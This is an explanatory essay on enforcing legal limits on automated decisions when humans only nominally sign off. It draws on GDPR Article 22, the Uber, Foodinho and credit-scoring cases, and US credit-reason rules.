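# Enforcing limits on AI decision-making when humans only sign off

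## What a cap on AI decisions is, and how human sign-off can hide a breach

A cap on AI decisions is a legal limit on which decisions, or what share of them, an automated system may make. Such limits protect people whom an organisation may want to dismiss, refuse a loan or take off a benefit, and they usually allow a decision if a human approved it. An approval on file proves that somebody clicked a button, but not that they decided anything, so a regulator who enforces the cap needs some way to check whether they did.

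A hypothetical lender uses software that recommends granting or refusing 5,000 loan applications a day, and one of three clerks clicks "approve" on each recommendation. Over an eight-hour day with no breaks, the clerks have about 17 seconds per file. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the three of them can properly review at most 144 files a day. The software effectively decides at least 4,856, even though all 5,000 carry a clerk's name.

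Those 4,856 are solely automated decisions, meaning that no person meaningfully reviewed them, whether or not someone formally approved them. The clerks give nominal sign-off, which is formal approval of an output that the person did not, or could not, assess. Under a law that forbids solely automated lending decisions, this lender commits thousands of breaches a day, none of which appear in its records.

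### Three forms of cap

The simplest cap is zero, meaning a ban on solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has imposed such a ban since May 2018. A legislature can also list decisions that only humans may make. California did this for one kind of decision in 2024, with a statute that lets only a licensed clinician deny care as medically unnecessary.

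A cap could also be a numerical share, e.g. a rule that software alone may make at most 80% of a firm's lending decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit and colleagues on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but it doesn't propose a limit on that fraction.

Some forms would cost the lender much more than others. The figures below are based on an assumed ten minutes per file and one refusal in every ten applications.

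| Cap | Files needing real review each day | Clerks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on solely automated decisions | 5,000 | about 104 |
| Software alone may decide at most 80% | 1,000 | about 21 |
| Refusals reserved to humans | 500 | about 10 |

Three clerks are too few under any of these rules, but the lender can report full compliance with all of them if it counts signatures. The numerical share has a further weakness. The lender would choose which files get a real reviewer, and the cheapest files to review are the ones where nothing is in doubt.

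### Why people want caps

One reason for a cap is to protect applicants. Software makes mistakes, some of them discriminatory, and applicants often can't see how it reached its answer. A human who looks at the case might catch a mistake, and gives the applicant someone to argue with.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about the total instead. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI does the work, institutions no longer depend on people in this way and lose much of the pressure to look after anyone. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, as each firm or ministry hands over a few more decisions because the software is cheaper or because its rivals have already done so. As in the lender's office, but on a larger scale, politicians might still ostensibly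 make the decisions while they ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is.

The paper's policy section therefore lists rules that would mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific domains and restrict AI ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues write that limits on AI "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", partly because countries that forgo the economic benefits could lose ground to countries that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. The case for protecting individual applicants doesn't depend on that assumption.

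The two motives also call for different evidence. An applicant wants to know who decided her case, while someone worried about the total wants to know how much people still decide overall. The latter could tolerate some misclassified cases if the errors went in both directions, but nominal sign-off only miscounts AI decisions as human ones, which overstates the human share.

### Article 22 and the rule against token involvement

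Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's traits or likely behaviour. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in guidelines they issued in 2018. On that reading, it binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains.

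The second paragraph lifts the ban in three situations: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the third paragraph gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The fourth paragraph sets tighter conditions for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

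So the cap at zero has exceptions, and an organisation with a huge volume of cases may be able to automate openly. In the guidelines' example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to produce a shortlist. That employer has to tell applicants about the automation, give them meaningful information about its logic, and have a person review the result for anyone who contests it. An employer who uses nominal sign-off to pass the same shortlist off as human work avoids these duties as well as the ban.

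The authorities anticipated this in the guidelines, which warn that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, a 2025 paper from a Dutch regulator). If an employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats these conditions and adds that participation has to be active, not just symbolic. The guidelines also tell organisations to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. This gives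 a regulator at least one document to compare with what the clerks actually do.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour and a critic of the plan, the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seemed less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reported that final talks can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position.

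### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. The 2018 guidelines cover authority and competence, and they cover information through the duty to consider all the relevant data. They don't mention time, which the three clerks most obviously lack, although it's hard to see how anyone could consider all the relevant data in 17 seconds.

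*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), is the fullest official treatment of these conditions. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It says the report is not a legal interpretation, so the report is better evidence of how review fails in practice than of what Article 22 requires. The report takes four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the system gives reviewers a means to intervene, and reviewers have the information to evaluate its output, the agency to override it, and "fitting intentions", roughly a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. The report covers time and expertise separately.

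A body that appears to provide oversight may have no authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An individual reviewer may have formal power to overrule the software but not use it, for fear of what happens if the software turns out to have been right.

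A reviewer's competence depends on the task. Most people can check whether a photograph shows someone driving, but checking a credit score or an MRI scan takes training. A reviewer without that training can rely on little except the software's apparent expertise. The time needed also varies with the task. EDPS contrasts confirming that a picture shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence.

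An explanation of the software's output can make the human review worse. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in short vignettes. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. An explanation from the lender's software might also make a clerk's decisions less accurate.

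Reviewers also need the right intentions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, giving some of them recommendations from a system designed to mitigate bias and others recommendations from a system without that design. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Intentions seem to me the hardest condition for a regulator to check, since a reviewer can have every resource and still see the job as processing files quickly.

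Even a reviewer who has all of this can fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. For settings where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and design the oversight accordingly.

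None of these conditions has a numerical threshold. According to the Dutch paper, nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Research doesn't fill that gap either, at least for language models. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability and found that the literature invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews decisions, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule them. Newer British and Californian rules define human involvement in the legal text. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, but a July 2026 regulation postponed those duties to December 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

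### Why evasion pays

Real review uses up much of the labour that automation saves. If the lender needed 15 minutes to decide a file from scratch before it bought the software, it would have needed about 156 clerks for 5,000 files a day. With the software, it needs 104 clerks if each file gets ten minutes of real review, a third fewer than before, and three clerks if sign-off is nominal.

At €40,000 a year per clerk, the gap between real review and nominal sign-off is worth about €4 million a year. If the lender has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught in any year, a fine would have to exceed €40 million to wipe out the expected gain. The GDPR's ceiling for breaches of Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so for a firm with a turnover below €1 billion even the maximum fine falls short. Raise the chance of detection to one in two and €8 million is enough.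 (This leaves out damage to the firm's reputation and orders to stop, both of which could matter more than the fine.)

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to circumvent it, and that companies may delegate authority to AI regardless of the letter or spirit of the law. Better software would strengthen that incentive, because each correct recommendation makes ten minutes of checking seem more wasteful. Nominal sign-off also provides someone to blame when a system fails. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats, and a clerk whose name is on 1,700 approvals a day could easily become one.

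A regulator who wants better odds of detection can draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Reasons for a particular decision. A clerk who never assessed the file can do little more than repeat the software's output.
- The override rate, i.e. the share of recommendations that reviewers change. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could mean blind acceptance or a good tool.
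- Review time, i.e. how long a reviewer spends on a case before approving or changing the output.
- Caseloads, which a law can also restrict directly with a fixed maximum per reviewer.
- Planted errors, i.e. known mistakes that someone inserts into the queue to test whether the reviewer catches them.
- Decision logs, with time-stamped entries for what the system produced, who reviewed it, what they saw and what they did.
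- Self-reports, in which the firm or agency itself states how far it automates its decisions.
- Audits by an outside party, often one that the organisation under scrutiny chose and pays.
- Supervisory examinations, in which a regulator with standing power to enter the firm reads its files and questions its staff.

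## Uber drivers cut off by software: how data protection authorities enforce the ban

Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so when drivers in other countries invoke the GDPR against it, Dutch courts or the Dutch data protection authority usually handle the case. Two such cases tested Article 22. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had closed three drivers' accounts by solely automated decision, although Uber said two employees had approved each closure. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers with no human involved. The court case is more relevant to nominal sign-off, because only the court had to decide whether an approval counted as a review.

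### Two reviewers in Kraków

The court case concerned four drivers from Britain and Portugal whom Uber accused of fraud between 2018 and 2020. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the two-step process that Uber described. Software called ERAF first checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then examined the case, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's output. Both had to agree before a driver lost their account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling.

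On paper, this review process is much better than that of the hypothetical lender with three clerks. Each case had two reviewers, either of whom could block the closure, and they were instructed in writing not to rely on the software alone.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021 without testing it. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) trace the outcome to a rule of Dutch civil procedure under which a court treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it. The drivers hadn't contested Uber's description of the risk team, so the court concluded that people had made the decisions and refused the drivers' request for information about the algorithm. The three legal scholars considered this part of the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions.

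About two weeks earlier, the same court had ruled in favour of six other drivers in a default judgment, because Uber failed to appear. According to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the court stated that the dismissals were based solely on automated processing and that Uber should reinstate the drivers. The later group lost because it did not challenge Uber's account, so neither judgment is evidence of what Uber's reviewers actually did.

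### What the Court of Appeal found missing

On appeal, the judges wanted to know how the reviewers had affected the outcome. For three of the four drivers, Uber didn't explain this, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a trade-press report, quotes the judges' further complaint that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

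Uber's own documents also counted against it. In *Between Humans and Machines*, a study of how European courts interpret automated decisions, Biber (2024) points out that the company's privacy statement described the deactivation of users identified as fraudsters as an automated decision. Uber's letters to drivers were very general and didn't mention any concrete conduct. That is what one would expect if nobody had looked closely at the file, although a company might also keep such letters vague on its lawyers' advice.

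The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed that. His letter also described the behaviour that led to the closure. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

Summaries of the ruling contradict each other. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the finding about a symbolic act, but its closing paragraph says that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. That was the district court's view in 2021. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers that includes one who advised the drivers' lawyer, confirms that the appeal judges overturned it.

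The most useful part of the ruling for enforcement is that Uber had to produce the evidence. Drivers can't see what happens in an office in Kraków, so if they had needed to prove that the reviewers were idle, they would almost certainly have failed, as they did in 2021. The appeal judges expected Uber to substantiate its claim, and when it didn't, they treated the decisions as solely automated. A company that does review its cases should find this easy. Uber could have shown how many of the software's flags its reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each file or what they wrote in it. It also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

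The ruling is less useful for judging whether a review was any good. The court inferred from Uber's silence that the review was symbolic, without catching a reviewer approving a file unread, so a company with better records might have won with the same reviewers. An interview is also an imperfect sign of a real review, because a reviewer could study a driver's trips for an hour without phoning him, or phone for five minutes with the decision already made. If courts come to treat an interview as sufficient, a platform could add a short scripted call to every account closure at a fraction of the cost of a real review. Still, a conversation gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have, and the driver can testify about whether it took place, which is rarely true of a click.

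### Why the drivers needed an explanation

The ruling didn't settle whether any of the drivers had committed fraud. Besides the finding on Article 22, three of them won a right to information. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, and the court ordered Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their respective weight at an aggregate level. Uber objected that fraudsters and competitors could exploit such details. The judges replied that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary to protect trade secrets, since Uber could give partial information.

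Uber didn't comply for two of the three drivers, and in October 2023 the district court found that it owed €584,000 in penalty payments, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The penalties were for withholding the explanation, not for the symbolic review. According to a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied only more information about the human review that the appeal judges had already dismissed, and had argued again that the decisions weren't automated. The judge refused to cap the payments, which went to the drivers and kept growing each day.

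The judge was satisfied with Uber's explanation to the third driver. As *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports, Uber had told him that an automated rule compared the number of rides he completed with the number of cancelled rides for which he collected a fee. He had collected a disproportionate number of these fees in a short time. He also wanted to know the ratio at which Uber treats a driver as a fraudster, but the judge agreed with Uber that disclosing it would make it easy to commit fraud just below the threshold. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gave the driver something specific to dispute, e.g. by showing that the passengers had cancelled for reasons outside his control, without revealing the threshold.

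The right to this information has a serious gap, however, because the Court of Appeal held that it applies only to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) considers this reading defensible but too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

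Under the narrow reading, a driver has a right to know how the software worked only once he has shown that the decision was solely automated. But he needs that information to show that the reviewers merely repeated the software's output. If a court accepts the human review as genuine, the company escapes the ban and can also withhold the logic that might reveal how little the reviewer added. The appeal judges eased this problem by making Uber substantiate its claim, but a driver still has to sue to get that far.

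### The €825 million fine

The other proceeding began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of about 170 Uber drivers. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main establishment leads cross-border cases, so the CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The Dutch authority started investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

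That title refers to an earlier fine from the same complaint. The drivers had raised several issues, and the Dutch authority dealt with them one at a time:

| Announced or imposed | Breach | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Failure to inform drivers properly | €10 million |
| July 2024 | Transfers of drivers' data outside the EU | €290 million |
| August 2026 | Solely automated decisions and inadequate information about them | €824,990,000 |

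The last decision, which the authority dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Software temporarily blocked drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and it permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were blocked. The French authority, CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

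No reviewer signed off in this case, even nominally, so the authority didn't have to establish how long anyone spent on a file or whether they understood it. That made the case easier than the one in Amsterdam, although the penalty was more than a thousand times as large.

The two cases seem to concern different steps of the same process. In fraud cases, the Dutch authority objected to the temporary block, which the software imposed before any human review. The four drivers in court were disputing permanent account closures, which came after the risk team's review. A company can split a decision this way and put reviewers only at the last step, when a driver may already have gone weeks without income. Article 22 also covers the earlier step if its effects are significant enough, and the authority decided that they were.

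The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after a €1.2 billion penalty against Meta, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. It equals roughly 2% of Uber's annual revenue, which the company reported as about $44 billion for 2024, and the legal maximum is 4%. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has appealed and that no court has made a final decision yet. In the earlier litigation, Uber argued that specially trained staff reviewed flagged accounts. That might be a good defence for permanent closures, but not for a block that took effect before the staff saw the case.

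According to the Board, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, Uber has since stopped the violations. A platform could do this by giving reviewers time to examine each case before a block, or by having someone approve each block as it comes up. The second option costs very little compared with €825 million, and it would turn an obvious breach into one that a regulator has to investigate to find. A fine for having no human in the process therefore gives other companies a strong reason to add one, but only a weak reason to let that person decide anything.

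### Inspections at an Italian delivery company

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent inspectors to Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, in July 2019 and examined how its software managed about 19,000 riders. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on customers' and merchants' ratings and on work in busy hours. Riders with higher scores could book shifts first, so a low score could leave a rider with little work even if nobody dismissed him.

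In June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It found that riders had no proper way to get a human to intervene, to express their view or to contest the algorithm's decisions. Article 22 requires these safeguards when a company automates a decision under a contract. The Garante also objected that Foodinho didn't adequately check whether its scores were accurate and fair. It ordered the company to set up the missing safeguards and verify its algorithms. Foodinho had 60 days to begin the corrections and another 90 to finish the work on the algorithms.

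A second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider killed in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. After he died, the company sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account because he hadn't complied with its terms. The message is strong evidence that nobody had read it with him in mind, but it doesn't prove that software decided to deactivate the account, since an employee could also have sent a template.

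The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. It found that the company, which by then had more than 35,000 riders, still lacked the required safeguards for its excellence score and order-assignment software. It also found that the app passed riders' location data to third parties, even while running in the background. The Garante ordered Foodinho to reword the messages it sends when blocking or deactivating riders, and to check the results of its algorithms periodically. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to verify riders' identity.

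Each Italian case took about two years, while Uber's drivers in the Dutch case waited six years from complaint to fine. The Italian inspectors could also examine systems that no rider would have known to complain about. But in 2024 the Garante found some of the same safeguards missing that it had ordered in 2021, so the first fine and its deadlines evidently hadn't been enough. That fine was €2.6 million, or about €137 per rider. A company could well spend more than that on giving each rider access to someone with the time and authority to reconsider a decision.

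### What data protection authorities can find out

An authority has a large advantage over a driver in court because the GDPR lets it demand information from a company, enter its premises and access its equipment. The Amsterdam judges had to work with what Uber chose to present. An authority could have ordered Uber to hand over the reviewers' training records, the case notes and the proportion of flags they rejected. It could also have selected the files itself, which matters because a company will naturally present its best ones.

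These powers only help once someone opens a case. It took organisations to start the Uber proceedings. The Ligue gathered the French complaints, and TaxiPoint credits a group called Worker Info Exchange with bringing the Dutch lawsuits on behalf of the union's members. A driver notices when his account stops working, and can talk to other drivers who received the same vague letter. A person whose loan refusal is signed by a clerk has much less reason to suspect that software made the decision. Nominal sign-off therefore reduces both the chance that anyone asks for an investigation and the chance that it succeeds.

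Delay weakens the fine further. The Dutch decision came four years after the end of the period it covers, and the appeal will add to that. Drivers who lost their income in 2018 gained nothing from a penalty that goes to the state eight years later. The €584,000 in court penalties was tiny by comparison, but the money was due to the drivers themselves and the court imposed it within six months of the order that Uber ignored. For getting a company to hand over evidence, a charge that grows every day may work better than a large fine at the end. (It still took more than 146 days in this case.)

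Some drivers are now seeking compensation without waiting for an authority. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a class action over the way Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides. The foundation claims in an extract from the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that software makes both kinds of decision without human intervention. The action covers people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in seven countries, including Britain. The Court of Appeal had already classed assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions in one of its parallel rulings of April 2023.

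Economists at the consultancy Oxera, hired by the foundation, estimated that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch dataset earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset the figures were 66.7% and £5,337. These are preliminary estimates for one side of a lawsuit, and the drivers who requested and shared their data may not be typical. Still, they show that access requests can produce evidence for a lawsuit, and how much money can depend on automated pricing. Rides are far too frequent for a person to meaningfully approve each price, so if the claim succeeds, Uber would have to change the system or find a legal exception, and hiring more reviewers would hardly be an option.

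### Changes to the law

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets a stricter rule for platform workers, requiring a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform can't openly automate these decisions. Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive* explains that member states had to introduce the directive's best-known measure, a presumption of employment, by December 2026. The rule on account decisions also covers self-employed drivers.

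A literal reading of the rule might allow a person to click "terminate" 1,700 times a day, but the directive's other provisions make this harder. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and must protect those staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. This protection addresses the worry that reviewers won't override decisions if it could get them into trouble. A worker who loses an account must also get written reasons, access to a contact person who can discuss the decision and, on request, a review with a reply within two weeks. These duties apply without first having to prove that the decision was solely automated, so they avoid much of the circular problem in the Uber case.

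How far they help will depend on national law. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into effect. A driver generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline he still has to rely mainly on the GDPR. Courts will also have to decide whether "taken by a human being" requires the person to have really considered the case. The Amsterdam ruling gives them a precedent for asking the platform to prove that the person did.

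The Digital Omnibus proposal could loosen Article 22 itself by replacing the present ban with a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The most important change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Under the current guidelines, the company has to show that no less intrusive method would work, and its case can fail if a human reviewer is available.

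Member states had seemed reluctant to restructure the article. They settled their position on 21 October 2026 and still have to negotiate with Parliament. If the Commission's version prevailed, a company could often rely openly on the contract exception instead of pretending that its clerks decide. It would then have to give people the right to a human review after the decision, the safeguard that the Garante twice found missing at Foodinho.

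## Credit scores: can a duty to give reasons force real review?

Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't explain what its reviewers had added. A law could require such an explanation for every refusal from the start. A clerk who must write down why she refused a loan has to open the file first, and the applicant can check her reasons against what he knows about his own income and debts. Credit is a good place to test this idea because EU judges have ruled on who owes an applicant an explanation and what it must contain, and American lenders have had to give reasons for decades.

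### The agency scores and the bank signs

Banks often buy scores from a credit agency, such as the private German company SCHUFA. Its score is a forecast of, for example, whether someone will repay a loan, based on the assumption that people will behave like others with similar characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

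If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to ask for the logic behind her credit score. SCHUFA didn't owe her the logic of an automated decision because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender generally couldn't supply the logic because it didn't have it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) described this as a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22.

The judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. They read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The decision must also significantly affect the person, and on this point the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency has already made an automated decision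 and needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU also confirmed the data protection authorities' view that the article is a prohibition.

This test is useful against nominal sign-off because it doesn't depend on what the bank's clerk did. If a clerk studies each file for ten minutes but refuses everyone with a low score, the score still determines the outcome. The Uber drivers needed a court to doubt that the reviewers in Kraków had done anything, whereas a borrower only has to show that a low score nearly always means refusal. A regulator could check this from the bank's records.

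But the test has no threshold. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on them, but it's unclear whether one that refuses 80% does. The judges also didn't examine any bank's files. An agency can therefore still argue that its clients rely less on its scores, and an Austrian agency soon did.

### A refusal within a minute

On 17 October 2023 a service company applied for an energy contract on behalf of an Austrian customer. The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, emailed him to welcome him as a new customer, then emailed again within the same minute to refuse him because of his credit rating. The supplier had queried the credit agency KSV1870, which returned a score of 403, according to the customer's complaint. Higher scores are worse, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with 400 or more.

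Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reconstructed the process from the parties' statements and the timing. It considered it impossible for a person to check the documents, query the database, decide and write the message in a minute. The supplier had also admitted that no human was involved. Without that admission, the timing would still be strong evidence, but a company could remove that evidence simply by waiting until the next morning to send its refusals.

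KSV1870 said that it had only made a recommendation and that the supplier alone had decided. According to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*, the agency's contracts also required clients to guarantee that they complied with data protection law and to indemnify KSV1870. The authority rejected the agency's defence on the basis of the SCHUFA judgment, since the score was the decisive criterion for the refusal and perhaps the only one.

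The authority found that both companies had made automated decisions but, oddly, that only the agency had breached Article 22. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, but the agency, KSV1870, had no contract with the customer and wasn't negotiating one. He also hadn't consented, and no Austrian law authorised the scoring. The authority banned the agency from scoring him for automated decisions unless he consents. The ban protects only him, but the authority's reasoning would apply to anyone in his position.

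The supplier won because it received so many applications, between 6,000 and 10,000 a month. The Datenschutzbehörde took the lower figure and assumed 30 minutes per manual check, which it called a deliberately low estimate. That came to 3,000 hours of work a month, or about 18 full-time employees, which the authority considered economically unreasonable.

That calculation seems too generous to the supplier, because the calculation assumes a person would check every application. Customers the software accepts have no reason to want a human review. If one application in ten failed the credit check, reviewing only those would take 300 hours a month, which is less than two full-time jobs. The reasoning also favours whoever automates most, since the hypothetical lender with 5,000 applications a day could make the same argument with far larger numbers.

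Still, the supplier had to offer a human review afterwards. It looked at the case again when the customer complained, and on 10 January 2024, 12 weeks after the refusal, it offered him a contract on less favourable terms. By then he had already signed a more expensive electricity contract elsewhere. The authority was satisfied with this, although a review that late is of little use to the customer.

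KSV1870 also reassessed its score and improved it after he complained. One person's letter was enough to get the error corrected, so a reviewer, if there had been one, might have caught it before the refusal.

### What counts as an explanation

KSV1870 and the supplier both broke their duty to explain. KSV1870 sent the customer a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score. The authority called this trivial because no other effect is conceivable. KSV1870 did give the direction of the effect for a few variables, e.g. that payment defaults lower the score and property raises it, but these were obvious. The supplier referred him to KSV1870's information and denied that it had made an automated decision.

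The authority ordered both to tell him within four weeks which of his data they had used, which mathematical and statistical principles they had applied, and how each input affected the result. An average person has to be able to understand the answer.

These requirements come largely from a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor credit risk. The agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This explanation would have justified granting her the contract, so it can hardly describe how anyone decided to refuse it.

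According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the duty is meant to let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The judges used that purpose to decide what the firm must explain. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because few people could use either. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can see which of her data went into the decision and how. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the firm might say that her score would have been high enough if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

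If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A firm can therefore no longer withhold its logic from everyone by calling it a secret.

Customers may wait a long time for such an explanation. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the new judgment to another credit agency and ruled that the agency had given inadequate information. The complaint dated from December 2018, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

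A regulator can also fine a firm for bad explanations alone. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. When the customers asked why, the company didn't give them adequate information. The announcement, HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), says the company had since made considerable efforts to improve its process, which reduced the fine substantially, and accepted the penalty.

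The Hamburg customers were unusually likely to notice a mistake because they had good credit and didn't expect a bank to refuse them. Someone with weak finances whom the software wrongly refuses will probably assume the decision was right. A duty to give reasons only when a customer asks will therefore uncover the most obvious errors first and may never reach the borderline cases, where human judgment would be most useful.

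None of this requires a human reviewer, though. Software can rerun the calculation with different data to show how the score would have changed, and it will do so more reliably than a clerk. The European duty helps people contest decisions that a firm admits are automated, or that a court treats as automated. But it doesn't show whether a clerk who signed a refusal had read the file.

### Reasons from a menu

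The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it isn't enough to cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the clerks at the hypothetical lender couldn't just write "score too low".

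The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that if the true reason isn't on the regulation's sample list, lenders may not tick the closest item instead. The circulars only set out how the agency interprets the law, and it can withdraw them, but the duty itself is in the statute and the regulation.

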